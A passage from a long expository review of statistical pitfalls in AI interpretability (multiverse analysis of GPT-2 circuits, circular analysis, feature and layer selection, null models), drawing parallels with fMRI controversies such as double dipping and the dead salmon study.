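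The direction of the test can change whether a component appears important. A researcher can corrupt one component in a run on the clean prompt, or restore one component in a run on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a network has two components and needs only one of them to answer correctly. Corrupting either one changes nothing because the other still works, so both appear unimportant. But restoring either one brings back the correct answer, so each appears to be enough on its own.

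### Faithfulness depends on how it is measured

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices in measuring how faithfully a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. They compared seven earlier studies and found that each had used a different combination of these choices.

They then retested a well-known circuit for name completion in GPT-2. The score is the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers:

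faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's score for the right name − circuit's score for the wrong name) / (model's score for the right name − model's score for the wrong name)

The original paper had reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the score rose, with a median well over 100%. It fell when they took replacement activations from single prompts instead of an average, or when they ablated at every position in the prompt instead of only those specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

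Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the faithfulness score. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives a faithfulness of 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real circuit, along with individual prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent.

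They also showed that some of these choices change what the test measures. They used a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.

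An earlier study had used this network to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and none had fully recovered the correct circuit. But the study had defined the correct circuit on the assumption that ablated activations are set to zero, while the methods replaced them with activations from other prompts or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the methods, all three got a perfect result.

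The choice of ablation is like the choice of control condition in fMRI, which determines what a contrast measures. Two circuits found with different ablations may both be correct answers to different questions, but a multiverse analysis would count them as a disagreement.

### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested all combinations of seven choices instead of varying one at a time. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file compatible explanations. Mahale used GPT-2, the name-completion task and the software library released by Miller and colleagues, and took every option from a published implementation.

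Mahale planned 18,480 analyses, combining seven discovery methods, 22 pairings of ablation method and corrupted input, two prompt formats, five seeds, four metrics and three cut-offs, and preregistered the design and thresholds before the main run. One discovery method crashed every time because of an error in the library, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off rule. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers were most involved (early, middle or late) and how many components took part (few, a moderate number or many).

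The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of analyses that led to claim c, and N is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 73.2%, far above the preregistered threshold of 20%. Of the analyses, 41.1% led to the most common claim, that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. Another 28.5% led to the second most common claim, that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

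Agreeing on one setting would not have helped much:

| Setting held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Corrupted input | 70.9% |
| Cut-off | 70.7% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

The seed decided which prompts the analysis sampled, and fixing it barely changed the overall flip rate. This shows that no seed favoured particular claims, but two analysts who differ only in their seed could still disagree. Fixing the seed would leave the overall flip rate unchanged even if the seed shuffled the claims at random, because analyses with the same seed would still differ in every other setting. Measuring the seed's effect requires comparing analyses that are otherwise identical.

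Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections out of 32,491. To remove this effect, Mahale limited the claim to which layers were involved and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%).

This is a fairer figure than 73.2%, though it combines two very different groups. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which, judging from the totals, was the one about many components in early layers. The two most common claims therefore contradict each other largely because one comes from enormous circuits and the other from tiny ones. A set of 10,000 connections is almost a third of the network, so few researchers would call it a circuit. Among same-size circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, the flip rate was between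 34% and 58% when the claim still included the number of components.

Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of connections that matched the real circuits in size. When Mahale compared only sets of equal size, real circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones, at 27.5% against 42.3%. When the comparison included sets of different sizes, the random sets had the lower rate, at 67.7%, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the network and so always leads to the same claim. The discovered circuits contain information about the network, but not enough for two analysts to count on reaching the same claim.

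### Different circuits or different descriptions

These flip rates would matter less if all the circuits did the same thing. Makou and colleagues found that circuits from different samples of prompts shared few connections in the largest model but worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. Mahale tested whether circuits did the same thing by checking which prompts each one answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.015.

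Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. That is true of the collection as a whole, but accuracy averaged only 51% at the low end, so many small circuits were failing at the task, just on different prompts. At the high end, accuracy reached 95% and raw agreement 92%, but kappa was still below 0.05 because it depends on whether circuits share their few errors. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time could easily pass the kind of test Makou and colleagues used, so their finding about changes in the prompts can be correct even though Mahale's wider range of settings produced circuits that behave differently.

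Mahale had also predicted that the written claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. The overall figures supported this by a wide margin. But with size held fixed, the gap fell short of the preregistered threshold at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five.

The study covers one small model and one task. The cut-off rule discarded 52.3% of the analyses. It removed 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone) but only 13 of the 3,960 that used comprehensiveness (how much performance drops without the circuit). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for more than half of the claims instead of the planned quarter. Another rule could have produced a different flip rate. Mahale preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size with a different architecture, and promised to report it whatever the outcome, but appears not to have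 published any results by early December 2026.

### How much agreement is enough

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to put in a regulatory filing. A claim is "filable" if the share of analyses that support the most common claim, π*, satisfies:

π* ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. The company lists every choice a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and reports π* along with the flip rate and the number of discarded analyses. In Mahale's study π* was 41.1%, below the requirements of 80%, 90% and 95%. The simplest version, with only two possible claims, reached 72.9%, still below all three.

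We can apply the same rule, at the 80% level, to the results from the 70 fMRI teams. The hypothesis that most teams confirmed would pass, as would the three that nearly all teams rejected. The other five would fail, because only 63% to 79% of teams gave the more common answer. Mahale's two-way claim falls within this range, and its flip rate of 39.5% is within the 34% to 47% found for those five hypotheses. On questions with two possible answers, circuit analysis in GPT-2 therefore looks about as sensitive to the analyst as fMRI analysis was on those five. The comparison is rough, because the fMRI teams picked their own methods while Mahale ran every combination.

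The rule is practical because a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis is best. But a vague claim can easily satisfy it. A program that reported only that "some components are involved" would get 100% agreement. A company could also raise π* by listing few alternatives, or many that barely differ. And the fMRI study shows that the most common answer can conflict with the combined evidence. The rule is best used to reject unstable claims, since a claim that passes may still be wrong.

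### What cheap computation changes

The effect of analysts' choices is much easier to expose in neural networks than in brains. It took 70 research teams to show this effect for one fMRI study. Mahale, working alone, did something comparable for a neural network circuit, and the paper is dated six days after the thresholds were fixed. Anyone can repeat the work by downloading GPT-2 and the library.

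Because analyses are easy to rerun, researchers can also more easily choose the one that gives the result they want. In Mahale's collection, 47.9% of the claims pointed to early layers and 43.6% to late ones, so a researcher who favoured either view could have found support for it quickly. Circuit studies also usually report a faithfulness score instead of a significance test, so readers can't apply a standard correction for the number of attempts.

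AI agents can now automate the whole process, including the choice of methods. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents based on four language models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, about football referees, programmers and American voters. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of 4,946 analyses, but the approved ones still reached conflicting conclusions. Agents encouraged to search for confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from agents with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% from agents with neutral instructions, so checking the work helped but did not remove the bias.

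These were ordinary statistical analyses, but an agent looking for circuits or labelling features has at least as many choices to make. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the agents' instructions along with the full range of results. An agent's instructions are easier to disclose than a human analyst's expectations, which gives automated research one advantage over the fMRI studies.

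With hundreds of analyses available, the hard part is working out how they differ. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue in *ForkSCOPE* that a list of choices drawn up in advance misses some important ones and so understates the uncertainty. They note that about a third of the 1,120 decisions identified in the agents' work did not fit the categories Bertran and colleagues had prepared. In an earlier study of 73 human teams, the choices researchers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. Balaji and colleagues' system instead extracts decisions from the analysts' code, including ones missing from the written reports.

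Mahale's grid has the same limitation, because it contains only options that one library offers. Adding more options would not necessarily improve it, since a multiverse analysis that includes poor choices can exaggerate the disagreement. Someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable and which of them answer the same question. Outsiders can challenge those decisions for GPT-2 by running their own versions, but only the company and those it gives access can run the analyses on a closed commercial model.

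## Selecting and testing on the same data

A researcher who uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it can report an inflated result, even after running only one analysis and disclosing every choice. Suppose a neuroscientist finds the voxels that respond more to faces than to houses, draws a region around them, and reports the region's average response from the same scans. Some of those voxels were selected partly because noise happened to favour faces, so the average overstates the true response.

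Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting and analysing on the same data when the selection would influence the result even if there were no effect.

Correcting for the number of tests does not solve circular analysis, which is a separate problem. A strict threshold makes it likely that the selected effect exists, but it inflates the measured size even more, because a weak effect needs more luck to pass.

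Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with simulated scans. They created a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D, then searched for it by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests. The search found the right region. But when they compared A with B in the selected voxels, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose noise raised A were more likely to be selected.

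### Decoding random numbers

The distortion can be much larger when researchers look for patterns across voxels. In an experiment that Kriegeskorte and colleagues reanalysed, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. They repeated the analysis on random numbers, and again after selecting the voxels without the test runs.

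| What the classifier had to identify | Voxels selected on all runs | Voxels selected without the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object, real scans | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Judgement task, real scans | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Either one, random numbers | About as high as in the real scans | Chance (50%) |

The classifier's training data excluded the test runs, but the voxel selection had already used them, so splitting the data afterwards did not make the test independent. The selection inflated a real result for object type and created a false one for the task.

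Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or other evidence may have supported the claims.

### Brain activity and personality

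*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) began with correlations that seemed too strong to be possible. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a different region's response to angry speech.

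Vul and colleagues calculated the highest correlation to expect between personality questionnaires and fMRI measures, assuming a reliability of 0.8 for the questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. With the average ICC of 0.397 that Elliott and colleagues later found for task fMRI, it would be about 0.56.

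Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations of this kind and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated the personality measure with every voxel, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues then simulated experiments with 10,000 voxels of pure noise and only 10 people. At that sample size, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.7 to be significant at the 1% level, so every voxel that passed appeared strongly correlated.

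Circular selection can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had picked the region because of its correlation in men, so only the men's correlation was inflated.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, arguing that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the published correlations only describe what the test found. In their simulation, noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They estimated from the survey by Vul and colleagues that the published correlations were inflated by about 0.12.

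In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but pointed out that researchers had interpreted the resulting correlations as effect sizes. One article reported that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. Vul and colleagues also noted that the studies with correlations of 0.8 had 12 people on average, compared with the 18 typical of the whole sample, which made inflated correlations more likely.

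They rejected the estimate of 0.12 because it came from comparing different studies. The inflation in a particular study depends on its noise and its true effect, so measuring it requires reanalyzing that study's data. They knew of only one such reanalysis, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56 and the share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%.

Five researchers with different views, including Vul and Kriegeskorte, later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions are common and severe errors less common. They disagreed about whether to publish circular estimates with a warning or leave them out. The exchange established that these correlations were inflated but did not settle the size of the inflation.

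### Searching a dictionary of noise

The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, all independent Gaussian noise. A researcher labels 100 prompts as honest or deceptive and looks for the feature that correlates best with the labels.

With 100 prompts, the correlation between one noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.10. It will be stronger than 0.40, in either direction, about once in 27,000 features. The chance that at least one of the 16,384 exceeds 0.40 is:

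1 − (1 − 1/27,000)^16,384 ≈ 0.45

The best correlation in the dictionary will therefore typically be about 0.40. When the researcher tests the same feature on fresh prompts, its correlation will be 0 on average. More prompts reduce the problem:

| Labelled prompts | Typical best correlation among 16,384 noise features | Standard deviation around 0 on as many fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
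| 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Selecting and testing on the same data also inflates real effects. To limit the chance of any false positive to 5% across the whole dictionary, the researcher would have to require a correlation of at least 0.45. A feature with a true correlation of 0.30 would pass in only about one sample in 20, and its average measured correlation in those samples would be about 0.48. The researcher would be right that the feature is related to deception but would badly overestimate the correlation.

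SAE features are not Gaussian, because most of them are zero on most prompts. This can make chance correlations weaker or stronger, depending on the labels. If half the prompts are deceptive, an on-or-off feature that fires on k of the 100 prompts, all with the same label, has a correlation of:

√(k / (100 − k))

With balanced labels, a feature that fires on 10 prompts can reach a correlation of at most 0.33, and a feature must fire on at least 14 to reach 0.40. This limits the chance correlations of very sparse features, but they can still look convincing by firing on only one kind of prompt. If all 16,384 features fired on 10 random prompts each, about 19 would fire only on honest prompts or only on deceptive ones.

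The risk is greater when the label is rare. Suppose only 5 of the 100 prompts are deceptive and each feature fires on two random prompts. By chance, about 33 features would fire only on deceptive prompts, and each would have a correlation of 0.62 with the label. Real features overlap, which reduces the number of independent chances for a false match, so these figures are only a rough guide for any particular SAE.

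### Reporting the best layer

A probe can separate its own training examples perfectly without having learned anything. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that a linear classifier with 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points, even if the labels are random. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Researchers therefore test probes on prompts that weren't used in training, just as fMRI researchers in 2009 knew not to test a classifier on its training data. A less obvious mistake is to test the probe at every layer and report the best test score.

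This inflates the score more when there are fewer test prompts and when the layers differ more. On 100 test prompts, the measured accuracy of a probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The best of 12 equally good, independent probes would score about 6.5 points too high on average. On 10,000 prompts, it would score about 0.65 points too high. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which should usually make the real inflation smaller.

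*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of selecting and testing on the same data for probes at 12 layers in each of several models. It compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. Depending on the task, the average difference was only 0.001 to 0.019.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, found a larger problem in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer but did worse than it when the researchers chose the intermediate layer on validation data. In one of these, an advantage of 0.006 became a disadvantage of 0.139. The intermediate layer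 kept its advantage in 11 other combinations, so the evidence for the usual claim that middle layers can hold more information was not always an artefact.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no meaningful inflation in the scores of probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Compared with a probe fixed at eight dimensions, one whose number of dimensions was chosen on separate data scored 0.005 lower in one model and 0.026 higher in another. This suggests that eight was a reasonable choice. But the paper didn't compare against the best test score from all the settings it tried, so it doesn't show how much picking that score would have raised the reported one.

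### Reporting the best feature or circuit

A feature chosen from thousands is more likely to have scored well by chance than a layer chosen from 12. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text supplied with it. The researchers ranked features on one dataset and tested the best on others. The top features often failed on the other datasets, even when the dictionary contained features that worked. Combining several top features did not solve the problem.

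Some of this loss has a different cause from the inflation in the noise example. A feature may track a concept well on one kind of text and poorly on another, no matter how many prompts the researcher uses to choose it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why probes built from SAE features lose accuracy on new kinds of data. An AI model ranked the features by relevance, and the researchers dropped those that seemed to reflect accidental patterns. This recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. In one case, they traced the failure to a feature that stopped tracking its concept on the new data.

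Grouping by an earlier measurement can also be circular. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons after a treatment, so they split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons appear to become more active, but this can happen without any real change, because some were quiet only by chance and then returned to their usual level. A researcher can make the same mistake with SAE features if they sort the features by activity on one set of prompts, fine-tune the model, and measure the features again on another set.

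Circuit discovery selects from even more candidates, often tens of thousands of connections. If researchers score a circuit on the prompts they used to find it, they may overestimate its faithfulness. The overestimate is not always large. The circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted were almost exactly as accurate on new samples of the same kind.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't help if the researcher selects circuits by the wrong measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task, each time with 100 discovery prompts separate from the evaluation prompts. It then compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. Sometimes the more faithful circuit performed worse on the held-out prompts. In these cases, for one method with ablated activations set to zero, it performed 11.75 percentage points worse on average. The average loss from choosing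 the more faithful circuit would be lower over all pairs, since this figure covers only those where that circuit did worse.

### Labels taken from the strongest examples

A label based on a neuron's strongest examples can change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions posted on Quora, neuron 221 of BERT, an early language model from Google, responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking out or handling objects.

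Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. Two people looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron or direction most strongly or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Random directions in the activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

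Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupied its own part of the activation space, and similar sentences lay close together. The ten sentences in a dataset that most activated a neuron could therefore come from a single cluster and share a topic, even if the neuron didn't respond to that topic elsewhere. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

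Researchers can make the same mistake when they label SAE features. Suppose a researcher reads the ten Quora examples that activate a feature most strongly, labels the feature "the meaning of songs", and checks the label on the next ten. The label will probably pass, because those examples come from the same cluster. A better check would include other datasets, inputs that activate the feature weakly, and questions about songs that don't activate it at all.

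Easy negative examples can also make a label look better than it is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that an SAE feature can correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar images while covering only part of the concept it is meant to detect. A feature labelled "dog" that fires on only a few breeds would miss most dogs but still pass a test that used pictures of lorries as negative examples.

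### Keeping the test separate

The simplest remedy is to split the data before analyzing it. The researcher uses one part to choose the layer, feature or circuit, along with its label and any threshold, and then tests that choice on the other part. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow any amount of exploration in the first part, provided the researcher doesn't go back and forth between the two. A researcher who sees a disappointing test score, changes the layer and tests again is selecting on the test data.

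When data are scarce, researchers can use **nested cross-validation**. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used it to predict, before a language model wrote a program, whether the program would work. The procedure was:

1. Set aside 20% of the 444 programming tasks as a test set.
2. Divide the other 80% into five parts. Train probes on four parts and score them on the fifth, rotating the parts, to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights.
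3. Retrain the chosen probe on the whole 80% and test it once on the 20%.
4. Repeat with 50 different splits.

The researchers chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and one of six other layers in the rest. The procedure gives a fair score for the whole method, including the choice of layer, but the variation in that choice is a reason not to claim that information about correctness peaks at layer 30.

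Researchers can also select by a criterion unrelated to the result, such as anatomy alone for an fMRI region or a layer fixed in advance for a probe. But criteria that only seem unrelated can still cause bias. Suppose a researcher has 900 honest prompts and 100 deceptive ones, selects features by the sum of their average activations in the two groups, and then tests the difference. The deceptive average is noisier because it comes from fewer prompts, so the selection favours features for which noise raised the deceptive average. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same bias in fMRI experiments with unequal conditions.

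**Selective inference** corrects for the selection mathematically instead of splitting the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested modelling the effect of selection but knew of no examples in brain imaging, and statisticians have since developed such methods. These methods calculate how likely each result would be given that it passed the threshold. In the dictionary example, where a feature must reach 0.45, a measured correlation of 0.48 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.30, but a measured correlation of 0.46 gives only about 0.05. The estimate drops so sharply because a result just above the threshold is nearly what noise would produce. The method also requires an exact selection rule, which researchers don't have if they browse features until one looks interesting.

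Fresh data are usually a better option for neural networks. An fMRI researcher has to recruit and scan more people to get them. Nichols, one of the five researchers in the joint discussion, wrote that life is too short and research budgets too limited to run every experiment twice. With a frozen network, a researcher can often generate 10,000 new prompts and record the activations in an afternoon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can reuse saved activations when they repeatedly split existing prompts.

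Fresh test data is harder to get when labeled examples are scarce. A researcher can easily write new name-completion prompts, but may have only a few dozen confirmed cases of a model deceiving its users. Those cases need the most careful use, because some features in a large dictionary can correlate strongly with a rare label by chance.

### When new prompts are not new enough

The five researchers in the joint discussion also considered when two sets of brain data count as independent. Separate scanner runs from the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires data from different people. Similarly, new prompts from one template can support a claim about that template, but a claim about the whole task requires new templates.

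*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used 500 prompts to find a circuit and another 500 to test it. In one task, all the prompts followed a pattern like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model had to supply a later year. Testing on separate prompts keeps accidents in the first 500 from inflating the result. But a circuit that depends on the year always being in the same position would still pass. It might then fail on a differently worded question, as an agreement circuit did when Wu and colleagues tried it on another prompt.

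A random split can also leak smaller details. If the same word appears in both halves, a probe may succeed by recognising it. *Character Information in Language Models* therefore kept all prompts about the same word together. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose a layer using only training data, and kept matched pairs of examples together when doing so.

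The type of text used to select a layer also matters. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions written in a textbook style and tested them on the same facts in other styles. Choosing one layer using all four styles gave an average performance drop of 0.080, while choosing it using only textbook prose gave a drop of 0.160. Moving to a different collection of questions caused a drop of 0.21. The scores measure how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and chance is 0.5, so a drop of 0.21 removes much of the probe's usefulness.

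*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used general validation data to choose layers for two lie-detection probes in a large Llama model, and arrived at layers 4 and 5. At those layers, the probes were weak or close to chance in most of the other tests. The paper reported these results as controls and used later layers, chosen with role-play examples, for its main comparison. Although the general validation data were separate from the tests, validation performance was a poor guide to test performance.

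A circuit may score poorly on a new template because it was already poor on the original one, not because it failed to generalise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one version of a task and tested them on held-out prompts from that version and on other versions. For circuits found with edge attribution patching, 17 of the 59 faithfulness scores on their own versions were below 0.3, and four of those were zero or negative.

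Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting separate scores for the prompts used for selection, fresh prompts from the same templates, and templates held out from the start. The drop from the selection prompts to the fresh ones measures the inflation from circular analysis. Any further drop on the held-out templates measures how much the finding depends on wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers also check, before intervening on a model, how closely the circuits from different templates cluster. If the circuits are widely scattered, an intervention that works on the tested templates may not work on a new one.

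## Finding structure where there is none

Testing a finding on new prompts can show whether it depended on accidents of the first sample, but not whether the method would report something similar for any network, including one that has learned nothing. To check that, a researcher can run the same analysis on a null model, a system that lacks the structure in question, such as the dead fish that is the best-known example in fMRI.

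### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. The photographs alternated with rest in an ordinary block design. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels they searched had a significantly higher signal during the photographs than during rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. One cluster of these voxels lay inside the salmon's brain cavity.

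At that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight false positives in 8,064 voxels. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because the software had blurred the images, which makes neighbouring voxels share noise and false positives tend to come in groups. Bennett had expected some false positives, but not where they appeared. In a blog post quoted by Stanford Law School, he describes three adjacent voxels along the midline of the brain, where a reader might take them for a real response.

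Many researchers at the time relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size to avoid false positives. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations by Vul and colleagues in which pure noise almost always produced clusters that passed a threshold of p < 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum.

### Correcting for many tests

One of the two common ways to correct for the number of tests is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the set. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, dividing 0.05 by 8,064 gives a threshold of about 0.000006 per voxel.

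The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. To keep it at 5% or less across m tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / m. It accepts everything up to the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit. These invented p-values come from five tests:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
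|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without correction, four results are significant at the 5% level. Three remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and one after Bonferroni. Bonferroni is often too strict for brain images because neighbouring voxels are correlated, so fMRI software usually controls the family-wise error rate with methods that account for the smoothness of the image.

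Bennett and colleagues found no active voxels in the salmon with either kind of correction, even when they raised the permitted error rate to 25%. Every major fMRI package already included these corrections. But only 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) in five journals in 2008 used one, and only 9 of 42 researchers did at one conference poster session. Bennett and colleagues suspected that the others did not want to risk losing their results.

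If a researcher tests 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against a label and 200 pass at a false discovery rate of 5%, about ten or fewer of the 200 should be false positives on average.

### When the correction fails

A correction can fail if its assumptions about noise are wrong. fMRI software can test single voxels or whole clusters. To test clusters, the analyst sets an initial threshold that voxels must pass to be included, and the software calculates how large a cluster chance would produce. That calculation assumes a particular pattern of correlation between neighbouring voxels.

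Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked three widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on real scans of people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses of randomly composed groups, treating the scans as if the volunteers had been doing a task. Since there was no task, at most 5% of the analyses should have found any activation. The packages met this standard when testing single voxels, but when testing clusters their false positive rate rose as high as 70%. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* adds that the cluster test failed only when the threshold used to define clusters was low.

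The 70% is the chance that an analysis contains at least one false positive, not the share of reported activations that are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains. The paper also stated that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, roughly the number in existence. Nichols later put the number affected at about 3,500, according to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols reports that the journal at first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation and not fact, but then agreed. The new wording refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

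Nichols also estimated that another 33% of studies had used no correction for multiple tests, according to Discover's *Cluster Failure*. By that estimate, the problem the salmon illustrated affected more than three times as many studies as the faulty cluster test.

*Cluster failure revisited* notes that some researchers have disputed whether resting scans are valid null data. A person at rest is still thinking, so the scans contain real brain activity. But a whole group's thoughts would rarely follow the same made-up task schedule, and the scans contain the noise of a living brain, which scans of a dead salmon lack. A good null model has to resemble the real system in everything except the structure being tested, which is also the main difficulty in building one for neural networks.

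### Networks with random weights

The usual null model for a neural network is the same architecture with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues popularized this comparison in 2018 with a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, some methods still produced convincing maps, so those maps could not have depended on anything the classifier had learned.

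In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn a randomly assigned label for each word. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on a control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

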